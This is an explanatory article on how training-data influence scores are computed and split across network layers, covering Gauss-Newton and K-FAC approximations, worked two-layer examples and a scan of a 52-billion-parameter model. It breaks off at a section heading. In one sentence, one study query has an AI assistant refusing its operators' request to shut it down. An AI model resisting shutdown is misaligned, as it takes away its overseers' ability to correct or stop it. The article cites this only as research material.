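# Splitting training-data influence scores by network layer

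## What an influence score measures, and why anyone would split it by layer

An influence score estimates how much a model's output would change if one training example had been given slightly more weight in training. For a language model, the output is usually the probability of a particular reply, so each score applies to one training example and one reply. Statisticians developed the underlying method, the influence function, in the 1970s to check whether a few data points were driving the results of an analysis. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into machine learning, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

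Common methods of computing the influence score produce a sum with one term per layer, and researchers have interpreted those terms as showing where in the network a training example has its effect. We need to know what goes into the score to judge that interpretation.

### Layers and gradients

Modern language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), and a last step called the unembedding converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP multiplies the token's numbers by one matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another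 matrix.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes both parts as reading from and writing to a shared "residual stream". Each part adds its output to a running total, and everything above it reads from that total. The layers therefore do not work independently, since changing the weights of layer 10 changes the input to every later layer.

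Training adjusts a model's parameters, also called weights, to reduce a loss. For a language model, the loss is the negative log-probability of the actual next token, summed over the text. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone increased slightly. A training step moves the parameters a short distance against the gradient. Since every parameter belongs to some part of the network, splitting a gradient by layer takes no extra computation.

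### From a counterfactual to a formula

The query is a prompt paired with the completion whose probability the score concerns. In one of Grosse and colleagues' queries, the prompt tells an AI assistant that its operators need to shut it down and asks for its consent, and the completion is the assistant's refusal. $f(\theta)$ is the log-probability of the completion given the prompt, for a model with parameters $\theta$.

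Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimise the average loss $\mathcal{J}(\theta)$ over $N$ training examples. Now give one example $z_m$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters become

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathcal{J}(\theta) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta)$ is the loss on that example. As $\epsilon$ varies, $\theta^\star(\epsilon)$ traces a curve through parameter space, the response function. An influence function is the slope of this curve at $\epsilon = 0$.

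The slope follows from the fact that the gradient is zero at a minimum:

$$\nabla \mathcal{J}(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^\star(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives $\mathbf{H}\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star) = 0$. Here $\mathbf{H}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{J}$, with a row and a column for every parameter. Solving for the slope, and then using the chain rule to pass from parameters to the query, yields the influence score:

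$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\,\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top\, \mathbf{H}^{-1}\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^\star).$$

In words, the score is the query gradient times the inverse curvature times the training gradient. The formula has a minus sign because extra weight on an example pushes the parameters in the direction that lowers that example's loss. A positive score means the example makes the completion more likely. On the scale Grosse and colleagues use, a score of 1 means that adding one copy of the training sequence would raise the completion's log-probability by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7.

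People use the formula because it takes less compute than answering the counterfactual directly, which requires training a new model for every example of interest. The formula requires multiplying the query gradient by the inverse curvature once, then computing one gradient and one dot product for each training example.

### What the inverse does

Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and its training loss near the minimum is $\tfrac{1}{2}(100a^2 + b^2)$. The curvature is 100 along $a$ and 1 along $b$. An extra example has a gradient of $-1$ in each parameter. Dividing the negative gradient by the curvature gives the rate at which each parameter moves as the example's weight increases, which is 0.01 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. The rate for $a$ is lower because even a small change in $a$ would spoil the fit to many other training examples, while hardly any of them depend on $b$. If the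 query is equally sensitive to both parameters, about 99 percent of the influence score comes from $b$.

Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. To show what goes wrong without it, they trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images for their effect on one test image of a 7. Because pixel values are never negative, leaving out the inverse Hessian made every training 7 appear helpful and every 1 appear harmful, even though many of the 7s were harmful.

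### Gauss-Newton, damping and the local question

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it. Neural networks satisfy neither assumption. Many parameter settings fit the data equally well, so the loss has no curvature in some directions and the Hessian has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the curvature at that point can be negative in some directions.

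In practice researchers replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix

$$\mathbf{G} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{J}_i^\top \mathbf{H}_{\hat{y},i}\, \mathbf{J}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{J}_i$ records how the network's outputs on example $i$ respond to each parameter and $\mathbf{H}_{\hat{y},i}$ is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. As Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, set out, the Hessian equals $\mathbf{G}$ plus a residual that contains the second derivatives of the network itself. Dropping the residual amounts to treating the network as linear in its parameters near their current values. For the usual losses $\mathbf{G}$ never has negative curvature, though it can still have directions with none. Hence the second repair, damping: one adds a positive number $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry and inverts $\mathbf{G} + \lambda\mathbf{I}$.

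Damping changes the influence score. With $\lambda = 10$ in the example above, the curvatures become 110 and 11, so $b$ counts for ten times as much as $a$ instead of a hundred times. If $a$ and $b$ were in different layers, the layers' shares of the score would change too. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ separately for each layer, at a tenth of that layer's average estimated curvature.

What does the repaired formula estimate? Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, answered with an object they named the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let $\theta^s$ be the weights at which training actually stopped. The PBRF is the solution, as $\epsilon$ varies, of

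$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(\theta, \theta^s\big) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

The term $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's prediction on example $i$ has drifted from its prediction at $\theta^s$. The middle term adds weight to the example of interest. The last term penalises moving the weights, so damping sets how tightly the new parameters must stay near the old ones. By construction, the trained weights minimise this objective at $\epsilon = 0$, whether or not training had converged. *Steering by Influence* (2026) states that the damped Gauss-Newton score is therefore the exact influence for the PBRF.

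Bae and colleagues tested this by deleting one training example at a time, twenty for each network. They compared the predicted change in test loss with the change produced by each of three procedures: retraining from the original starting point, continuing to train from the finished weights, and solving for the PBRF. The Pearson correlations on images of handwritten digits were as follows.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Continued training | PBRF |
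|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Correlations over twenty deletions are noisy, so the individual retraining figures are weak evidence. The PBRF column is high throughout, though, and Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately measure a different quantity from the one people had assumed. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise reports that the original formulation performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a classical way around its assumptions.

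The score describes how a finished network would respond to a small change in its training data, with its predictions and weights both held close to their current values. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss the formation of complex circuits during training and large-scale reorganization of the model's internal representations. This matters for any claim about location, because a layer could have been essential to learning something early on and still barely respond to one more example at the end.

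### The version without curvature

Some methods leave the curvature matrix out. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed TracIn, which starts from a single training step. A step of size $\eta$ on example $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$, so the loss on a query $z_q$ falls by roughly $\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_q)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$. Adding this up over all the steps that used $z$ gives its influence. Since nobody wants to replay a whole training run, the practical version sums over $k$ saved checkpoints:

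$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_q,\theta_i).$$

On a small digit classifier, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the one-step approximation and the loss changes they measured. TracIn scores also differ from the effect of removing an example. If the training set contains near-copies of an example, removing one may change almost nothing even though they matter together, but TracIn credits each copy with the loss reduction at the steps that used it.

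If TracIn uses only the final weights, it reduces to a dot product of two gradients. This is the influence formula with the identity matrix in place of $\mathbf{G}$, and in the two-parameter example it would give $a$ and $b$ equal shares. Heavy damping has the same effect, since $(\mathbf{G} + \lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}$ approaches $\mathbf{I}/\lambda$ once $\lambda$ is much larger than every curvature in $\mathbf{G}$. Grosse and colleagues found that the dot product tracked the PBRF less well than scores that use curvature, both on small networks and on an 810-million-parameter language model. For the language model, the sequences with the highest dot products had no noticeable relationship to the query.

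### Testing a score

Agreement with the PBRF shows that a calculation accurately estimates the quantity it is meant to estimate. Most users want to know what would happen if they changed the data and trained again. The usual test of that is the linear data-modelling score (LDS), from *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023). One draws random subsets of the training set, trains a model on each, and records each model's output on the query. The attribution method predicts each output by adding up the scores of the examples in that subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over queries. Park and colleagues found that the influence-function estimators available at the time did badly on this test.

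Hong and colleagues ran the test on small digit classifiers, retraining 50 times on each of 100 random halves of the data, for a total of 5,000 models per setting. The LDS was higher when the curvature matrix was closer to the true Hessian. Replacing the Hessian with $\mathbf{G}$ lowered the LDS much only early in training. After 10 passes through the data, this replacement accounted for about 72 percent of the LDS lost between the exact Hessian and the crudest approximation they tried. After 1,000 passes, it accounted for about 5 percent.

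Evidence from large language models is less favorable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data. The other common test, which *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes alongside LDS, checks whether a method ranks known supporting examples first. Even a sensible-looking ranking can mislead. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that an example may score highly for a feature that merely tends to accompany the property under study.

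LDS cannot check the scores for individual layers, because it tests a prediction about the model's output, and retraining the whole network does not reveal each layer's true contribution. If one layer's term is too high and another's is too low by the same amount, the total and its LDS are unchanged.

### Why look at layers separately

One reason to split influence by layer is to save computation. A large model's gradients are as big as the model, and its curvature matrices are far bigger, so researchers have often computed influence from the last layer alone. Pruthi and colleagues list "cherry-picking layers" as one way to make TracIn practical. They deliberately corrupted some of an image classifier's training labels, then ranked the examples using only the last layer, and found more than 80 percent of the corrupted labels in the first fifth of the ranking. Wrong labels may be unusually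 easy to detect from the last layer because it is closest to the label. Grosse and colleagues warn that a subset of layers can miss influential sequences, and they cite earlier work by Feldman and Zhang in which a single layer failed to capture an example's overall influence.

The other reason is to learn where in the network training acts. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the split can help show which parts of a network are involved in learning a given kind of information. They report that influence scores from the middle layers tend to be higher for training text with a more abstract connection to the query. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) presents this as a link to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computations. *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, a talk on the same project, proposes finding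 exactly which parameter matrices the influential sequences modify.

That programme works only if a layer's term identifies a mechanism, meaning a place where the example changes how the model produces its answer. It is still an open question whether the term does this or whether the division among layers follows from how researchers approximated the curvature of the loss.

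## How one score becomes a sum over layers

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the curvature matrix has about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, so it is too large to store, let alone invert. The approximation that makes the calculation feasible also turns the score into a sum over layers.

*Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced this approximation, K-FAC, to speed up training. K-FAC approximates the Fisher information matrix, which equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for the language models discussed here. To estimate the Fisher matrix, one runs the model on training text, samples next tokens from the model's own predictions, and computes the gradient for those samples. Each entry is the average product of two parameters' gradients. Since these gradients average to zero, the matrix is a covariance matrix, and a large entry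 means the two parameters' gradients vary together.

### One block per layer

Grouping the parameters by layer turns the matrix into a grid of blocks. The block $\mathbf{G}_{\ell\ell}$ on the diagonal holds the curvature within layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{G}_{\ell m}$ holds the curvature between layers $\ell$ and $m$. K-FAC first sets every block off the diagonal to zero. For three layers:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \mathbf{G}_{11} & \mathbf{G}_{12} & \mathbf{G}_{13} \\ \mathbf{G}_{21} & \mathbf{G}_{22} & \mathbf{G}_{23} \\ \mathbf{G}_{31} & \mathbf{G}_{32} & \mathbf{G}_{33} \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} \mathbf{G}_{11} & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \mathbf{G}_{22} & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \mathbf{G}_{33} \end{pmatrix}.$$

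This is the block-diagonal approximation, and the discarded entries are the cross-layer curvature. Hong and colleagues write each discarded block as

$$\mathbf{G}_{\ell m} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{J}_{i,\ell}^\top\, \mathbf{H}_{\hat{y},i}\, \mathbf{J}_{i,m},$$

where $\mathbf{J}_{i,\ell}$ is the part of $\mathbf{J}_i$ for the parameters of layer $\ell$. The block is large when changes to the two layers move the outputs in similar ways. Such overlap is plausible in a transformer, because every layer adds to the same running total and a later layer can partly undo what an earlier one has added.

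### Each block as a product of two small matrices

One layer's block is still too big. A weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries.

K-FAC's next step relies on the form of the gradient. The layer multiplies its input activations $a$ by the weight matrix to produce outputs $s$. Let $g_j$ be the gradient with respect to output $j$. The gradient for the weight that connects input $i$ to output $j$ is then $a_i g_j$, and the block's entry for two weights is the average of a product of four numbers. K-FAC replaces it with a product of two averages:

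$$\mathbb{E}[a_i a_{i'}\, g_j g_{j'}] \approx \mathbb{E}[a_i a_{i'}]\;\mathbb{E}[g_j g_{j'}].$$

In matrix form, $\mathbf{G}_{\ell\ell} \approx \mathbf{A} \otimes \mathbf{S}$, where $\mathbf{A} = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ is the covariance of the activations (without subtracting the mean) and $\mathbf{S} = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$ is the covariance of the output gradients. Here $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. In the example above, $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$ together have 17 million entries. The inverse also takes little compute, because $(\mathbf{A}\otimes\mathbf{S})^{-1} = \mathbf{A}^{-1}\otimes\mathbf{S}^{-1}$.

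The replacement would be exact if the activations were statistically independent of the gradients. Martens and Grosse call it a "major approximation" and doubt that any realistic assumptions would make it exact. It did, however, reproduce the coarse structure of the matrix for a small digit classifier. *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (2018) cites a result that the replacement is exact for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers.

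The error can be seen with a single weight. Suppose its input activation $a$ and the gradient $g$ at its output are both 2 on the same half of the examples and 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of $a^2g^2$, which is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $g^2$ and gets 4. With no damping, the weight's contribution to an influence score would then be twice what it should be. If such errors are larger in some layers than in others, the layers' shares of the score also change.

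### Correcting the eigenvalues

George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, introduced the correction that most large-scale influence studies now use, EK-FAC. Any curvature block has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and a curvature along each, its eigenvalue. In K-FAC each eigenvalue is the product of an eigenvalue of $\mathbf{A}$ and an eigenvalue of $\mathbf{S}$. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions $u_k$ but measures the curvature along each one directly, by projecting the layer's gradients onto it and averaging the squares:

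$$\Lambda_k = \mathbb{E}\big[(u_k^\top \nabla_{\theta_\ell})^2\big].$$

For the single weight above, this gives the correct value of 8. Damping only requires adding $\lambda$ to each $\Lambda_k$ before inverting.

George and colleagues proved that, for these directions, EK-FAC's eigenvalues minimize the summed squared error over all entries between the approximation and the true block. EK-FAC is therefore never worse than K-FAC on that measure. George and colleagues caution that a closer approximation of the block does not guarantee a closer approximation of its inverse multiplied by a gradient, the product used to compute an influence score. Hong and colleagues add that EK-FAC does not correct the directions themselves, so it misses any curvature that links one of K-FAC's directions to another.

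In a transformer, each weight acts on every token, so its gradient is a sum over tokens. The curvature would grow in proportion to $T$ if the gradients at $T$ tokens were independent, and in proportion to $T^2$ if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues estimated $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$ as though the tokens were independent, then used the full summed gradients to measure the eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues can reflect correlations between tokens.

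EK-FAC improves the estimate of each layer's own block. It leaves the cross-layer blocks at zero.

### The sum over layers

Let $\mathbf{q}$ be the query gradient and $\mathbf{r}$ the training gradient with its sign reversed. Let $\mathbf{C} = (\mathbf{G} + \lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}$. The influence score is $\mathbf{q}^\top\mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{r}$, and writing it out by layer gives

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{m'=1}^{L} \mathbf{q}_\ell^\top\, \mathbf{C}_{\ell m'}\, \mathbf{r}_{m'} .$$

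A network with 50 layers has 2,500 of these terms. Fifty involve a single layer, and the other 2,450 combine the query gradient at one layer with the training gradient at another.

The inverse of a block-diagonal matrix is also block-diagonal, and each of its blocks is the inverse of the original block. Under K-FAC or EK-FAC, all 2,450 mixed terms therefore vanish:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) \approx \sum_{\ell} \mathbf{q}_\ell^\top\, \hat{\mathbf{C}}_\ell\, \mathbf{r}_\ell .$$

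Here $\hat{\mathbf{C}}_\ell$ is the inverse of layer $\ell$'s approximated block after damping, and each summand is a layer term. Grosse and colleagues describe this split as the silver lining of the independence assumption, since it lets them attribute an example's influence "cleanly" to specific layers. This is possible because the approximation removes the mixed terms, so they are never calculated.

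The method is still standard. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, describe their use of it as "treating cross-layer curvature as zero". However, researchers choose different blocks. Grosse and colleagues include only the MLP weight matrices and treat them as independent of one another. For their 52-billion-parameter model, they also split $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$ into two blocks each to save memory. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* fits separate EK-FAC blocks for a selected set of MLP layers. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) gives each MLP weight matrix its own K-FAC block.

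In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) put an attention head's query and key weight matrices into one larger block. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens a given token draws on by comparing the outputs of these two matrices (this "query" is unrelated to the query of an influence score). Separate blocks would set the curvature between the matrices to zero, even though neither affects attention without the other. For heads that copy repeated patterns, Chen and colleagues add up three terms: one for the joint block and one for each of the head's two remaining matrices. They argue that the curvature left out between these three blocks is negligible because the joint block already contains the strongest interaction. Four separate blocks would have given four terms with different values for the same head and training example.

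### Splitting by token

The training gradient is a sum over the tokens of the training sequence, $\mathbf{r}_\ell = \sum_t \mathbf{r}_{\ell,t}$. Substituting this into a layer term splits the term into one score per token:

$$\mathbf{q}_\ell^\top\, \hat{\mathbf{C}}_\ell\, \mathbf{r}_\ell = \sum_{t} \mathbf{q}_\ell^\top\, \hat{\mathbf{C}}_\ell\, \mathbf{r}_{\ell,t} .$$

This step needs no new approximation, but Grosse and colleagues warn that a token's term does not measure that token's effect. The gradient at one position depends on activations that carry information from all earlier tokens, and on output gradients that carry information from all later ones. If attention heads gathered the meaning of a sentence at its full stop, the full stop could receive a large score even though removing it would change little. The terms are also offset by one position, because the model predicts each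 token from the position before it. When "George" is the influential prediction in "President George Washington", the high score falls on "President".

They also tried to measure a token's effect more directly, by asking how the influence would change if they erased it. For a token as a prediction target, they removed its contribution to the loss. For a token as an input, they set its embedding to zero, though they did not find this definition of erasure fully satisfying. One of their queries pairs the prompt "Water is composed of" with the completion "hydrogen and oxygen". In the most influential training sequence for this query, the simple split gives a high score to the word "of", while erasing inputs picks out "water" and erasing targets picks out "hydrogen".

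The token terms add up exactly to the total, but they do not measure what most readers would assume. Layer terms need the same scrutiny.

### What a layer's term predicts

Suppose that developers gave a training example slightly more weight and allowed only layer $\ell$ to adjust, with all the other layers frozen at their trained values. Let $\delta$ be the change in that layer's weights. Close to the trained weights, the objective that defines the PBRF becomes, apart from a constant,

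$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top(\mathbf{G}_{\ell\ell} + \lambda\mathbf{I})\,\delta \;-\; \epsilon\,\mathbf{r}_\ell^\top\delta .$$

The minimum is at $\delta = \epsilon\,(\mathbf{G}_{\ell\ell} + \lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{r}_\ell$. The completion's log-probability then changes by $\mathbf{q}_\ell^\top\delta$, which is $\epsilon$ times the layer term.

With an exact block, a layer term is the predicted effect of the example if only that layer could change. An EK-FAC block gives an estimate of that effect. The total that Grosse and colleagues report likewise leaves out any influence from changes to the attention weights, embeddings and other remaining parameters, because they hold those fixed.

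When only one layer's weights change, the Gauss-Newton matrix can be a very good substitute for the Hessian. Hong and colleagues point out that the two matrices have identical diagonal blocks in networks with piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. They give the example of a network with one weight in each of two layers, $u = w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$. The output is linear in $w_2$ if $w_1$ is fixed, and linear in $w_1$ if $w_2$ is fixed and $w_1x$ stays on the same side of zero, but it is not linear in both together. Even a full Gauss-Newton matrix therefore misses some of the interaction between layers, and Grosse and colleagues say that it cannot model learning that depends on nonlinear coordination among several weight matrices.

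Training changes all the layers at once. The frozen-layer effects add up to the joint effect only if no layer's change affects how much the others should change. Heo and colleagues describe a similar problem with groups of training examples. A group's score is usually the sum of its members' scores, but they note that this additivity comes from the first-order approximation and is not a property of retraining. Two near-duplicate examples can each have a large score even though adding both to the training set does little more than adding one. Two layers can be redundant in much the same way, as a small example shows.

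### Two layers with shared curvature

Take a network with two layers and one parameter in each. The curvature is 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it, and there is no damping:

$$\mathbf{G} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{G}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.778 & -2.222 \\ -2.222 & 2.778 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The query gradient is $\mathbf{q} = (1, 1)$, so the query is equally sensitive to both layers. The negated training gradient is $\mathbf{r} = (1, 0)$, so the training example directly affects only layer 1.

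The block-diagonal approximation replaces 0.8 with 0, so the layer terms become 1 and 0, and the total is 1. Each term correctly gives the effect of its layer when the other layer is frozen. If layer 2 is frozen, layer 1 moves by 1 and the query changes by 1. If layer 1 is frozen, layer 2 does not move, so the query does not change.

With the full matrix, the weights move by $\mathbf{G}^{-1}\mathbf{r} = (2.778, -2.222)$. Layer 2 moves a long way, even though the training gradient there is zero. The reason lies in the cost to the rest of the training data, which for changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ is

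$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + 1.6\,\delta_1\delta_2\right).$$

Increasing layer 1 disturbs the model's predictions on the other data, and decreasing layer 2 cancels most of the disturbance. For any given $\delta_1$, the disturbance is smallest when $\delta_2 = -0.8\,\delta_1$, which reduces it from $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta_1^2$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.36)\,\delta_1^2$. With this offset, the curvature for layer 1 is only 0.36, so layer 1 moves by $1/0.36 = 2.778$, compared with 1 on its own. Layer 2 moves by $-0.8 \times 2.778 = -2.222$. Since the query depends equally on both layers, layer 2's decrease cancels most of the gain from layer 1, and the total is 0.556.

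The score of 0.556 can be divided between the layers in more than one way. Multiplying each layer's movement by its query gradient gives 2.778 and −2.222, which assigns the score to the layers whose weights move. Applying the inverse to the query gradient first gives $\mathbf{G}^{-1}\mathbf{q} = (0.556, 0.556)$. Multiplying each layer's entry by its training gradient then gives 0.556 and 0, which assigns the score to the layer where the training gradient enters.

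We can also release the layers one at a time. Releasing layer 1 first changes the query by 1, and releasing layer 2 then subtracts 0.444. If we release layer 2 first, the query doesn't change, and releasing layer 1 then adds the whole 0.556.

| Way of dividing the score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-diagonal curvature | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Full curvature, by the layer whose weights move | 2.778 | −2.222 | 0.556 |
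| Full curvature, by the layer where the training gradient enters | 0.556 | 0 | 0.556 |
| Full curvature, releasing layer 1 and then layer 2 | 1 | −0.444 | 0.556 |

If the training example also acted on layer 2, so that $\mathbf{r} = (1, 1)$, each layer on its own would change the query by 1. The block-diagonal total would be 2, but the joint effect would be 1.111 because the two layers largely duplicate each other.

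### No single split is privileged

The division into 2.778 for layer 1 and −2.222 for layer 2 correctly describes which weights change. But it gives layer 2 a large negative term even though the example's gradient there is zero, and it gives layer 1 a term five times the total. The division into 0.556 and 0 is better for finding where the example's gradient enters the network.

The formula gives no reason to prefer either way of assigning the score to layers. The curvature matrix is symmetric, so $\mathbf{q}^\top\mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{r}$ equals $\mathbf{r}^\top\mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{q}$, and swapping the query and the training example swaps the two assignments. Any weighted average of the two also adds up to 0.556. Equal weights, for example, give terms of 1.667 and −1.111. With cross-layer curvature, the total is well defined, but how to divide it among layers is a choice.

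The order of the arithmetic can even determine this choice. Iterative methods such as LiSSA estimate the product of the inverse and a gradient without first setting the cross-layer blocks to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a recent one, ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to speed up the iterations. Researchers usually apply the inverse to the query gradient. If they then group the products by layer, they assign the score to the layers where the training gradient enters. Applying the inverse to the training gradient instead would give the same total but different layer terms. Under the block-diagonal approximation, both orders give the same layer terms.

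All of these splits would agree if the off-diagonal blocks of the inverse were zero, and Martens and Grosse give a reason to expect them to be small. Each row of an inverse covariance matrix contains, up to a scaling factor, the coefficients for predicting one variable from all the others. In the two-layer example, the best prediction of layer 1's gradient is 0.8 times layer 2's gradient, with an error variance of 0.36. These two numbers also determined how far the layers moved. In a real network, each weight shares its layer with thousands or millions of others. If their gradients already predict its gradient well, gradients from other layers add little to the prediction, so the corresponding entries in the inverse are small even when gradients are strongly correlated across layers.

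Martens and Grosse checked this on a partly trained digit classifier with four hidden layers of 20 units each. The inverse was roughly block-diagonal, although the matrix was not. The largest entries outside the diagonal blocks linked neighbouring layers, and a second version of K-FAC that includes those links approximated the inverse significantly better. Grosse and colleagues use the simpler version, which omits the links.

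Hong and colleagues also cite a proof that off-diagonal blocks shrink relative to diagonal ones as the number of output classes grows. This is encouraging for language models, which have tens of thousands of possible output tokens. The proof covers linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random initialisation. For deeper networks, Hong and colleagues caution that the accuracy of the approximation depends on how much the layers' effects on the output overlap in practice.

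## What a scan of a 52-billion-parameter model found

The influence-score evidence that a language model's middle layers carry its more abstract generalizations comes from one study. Grosse and colleagues scored millions of training passages against dozens of queries, split the scores by layer, and read the passages that ranked highest. They concluded that the middle layers "seem to be responsible for the most abstract generalization patterns". By "abstract" they mean that a passage shares a theme or kind of reasoning with the query, not just wording.

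### How the scan worked

The study used four pretrained models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Many of the queries came from conversations with an early AI assistant, and others were plain sentences to complete. The assistant was a larger model than any of the four, fine-tuned (trained further) for conversation. For the conversation queries, the scores therefore describe how training text affects the probability that a smaller, pretrained model assigns to another model's reply.

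Computing a gradient for every passage in the pretraining data would take about as much compute as pretraining, so Grosse and colleagues first tried a keyword filter that kept the 10,000 passages with the most distinctive words in common with the query. The filter discarded passages that made a similar point in different words, which made it unsuitable for studying abstraction, so they switched to scanning unfiltered text. They estimated from the distribution of the highest scores that 5 million passages would usually contain as many highly influential ones as the filter had found, and they scanned at least 10 million, each 512 tokens long. This is still a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some passages with higher scores.

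No single passage had much influence. On the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight plotted queries had a passage scoring above 1. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Reading only the top-ranked passages shows the strongest contributors but can miss most of the influence.

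Grosse and colleagues scored only the MLP weights, noting that MLPs hold most of a transformer's parameters and that earlier experiments had traced factual knowledge to them. To compare queries, they divided the layers into nine consecutive blocks and added up the layer terms in each.

### Where the influence fell

The researchers took the 500 highest-scoring passages for each of 50 randomly selected queries, which gave 25,000 scores for each block. The block averages were nearly equal from the bottom of the 52-billion-parameter model to the top. This is one reason they warn against computing influence from only some of the layers.

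Individual queries looked quite different from the average. The table gives the main patterns for the largest and smallest models.

| Kind of query | Example | 52 billion parameters | 810 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised quotation | The first line of *Anna Karenina* | Upper layers | Upper layers |
| Simple fact | What water is composed of | Upper layers | Upper layers |
| Mathematics and code | A word problem about selling clips; a binary search | Middle layers | No clear pattern |
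| Translation | English into Mandarin | Middle layers | Middle layers |
| Role-play | A superintelligent agent's plan for making paperclips | Mostly middle, with some in the lower and upper layers | Mostly middle, with exceptions |

Grosse and colleagues suggest that influence for mathematics and code shows no pattern across layers in the smaller model because that model generalizes poorly in those areas. The passages support this. The code query is a binary search whose variables have uninformative names such as A and B, which removes the obvious verbal clues. For the largest model, one of the top passages is a binary search in Java with ordinary variable names, while the passage shown for the smallest model just repeats the letters A, B and C. If the smaller model had learned little about algorithms, we would not expect its influence to concentrate in the layers that handle them.

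The differences between queries are better evidence than the finding that influence is spread evenly across layers on average. Each layer's estimated curvature and damping were the same for every query. An error that doubled all of one layer's terms would double them for both quotations and mathematics, so it could not explain why their influence peaks in different layers. An error that affected only some directions within a layer still could. The average is more vulnerable to error because a change in any layer's damping would change that layer's share of it.

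However, the completions differ in length as well as abstractness. The factual ones are a few words long, such as "hydrogen and oxygen" and "the Consumer Price Index", while the answer to the word problem takes several lines of working and the translation is a full paragraph. When a short completion depends on one or two exact words, its influence might be concentrated in the upper layers whatever its subject. Testing short abstract completions and long literal ones would help separate the two explanations.

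### Ranking passages by one third of the layers

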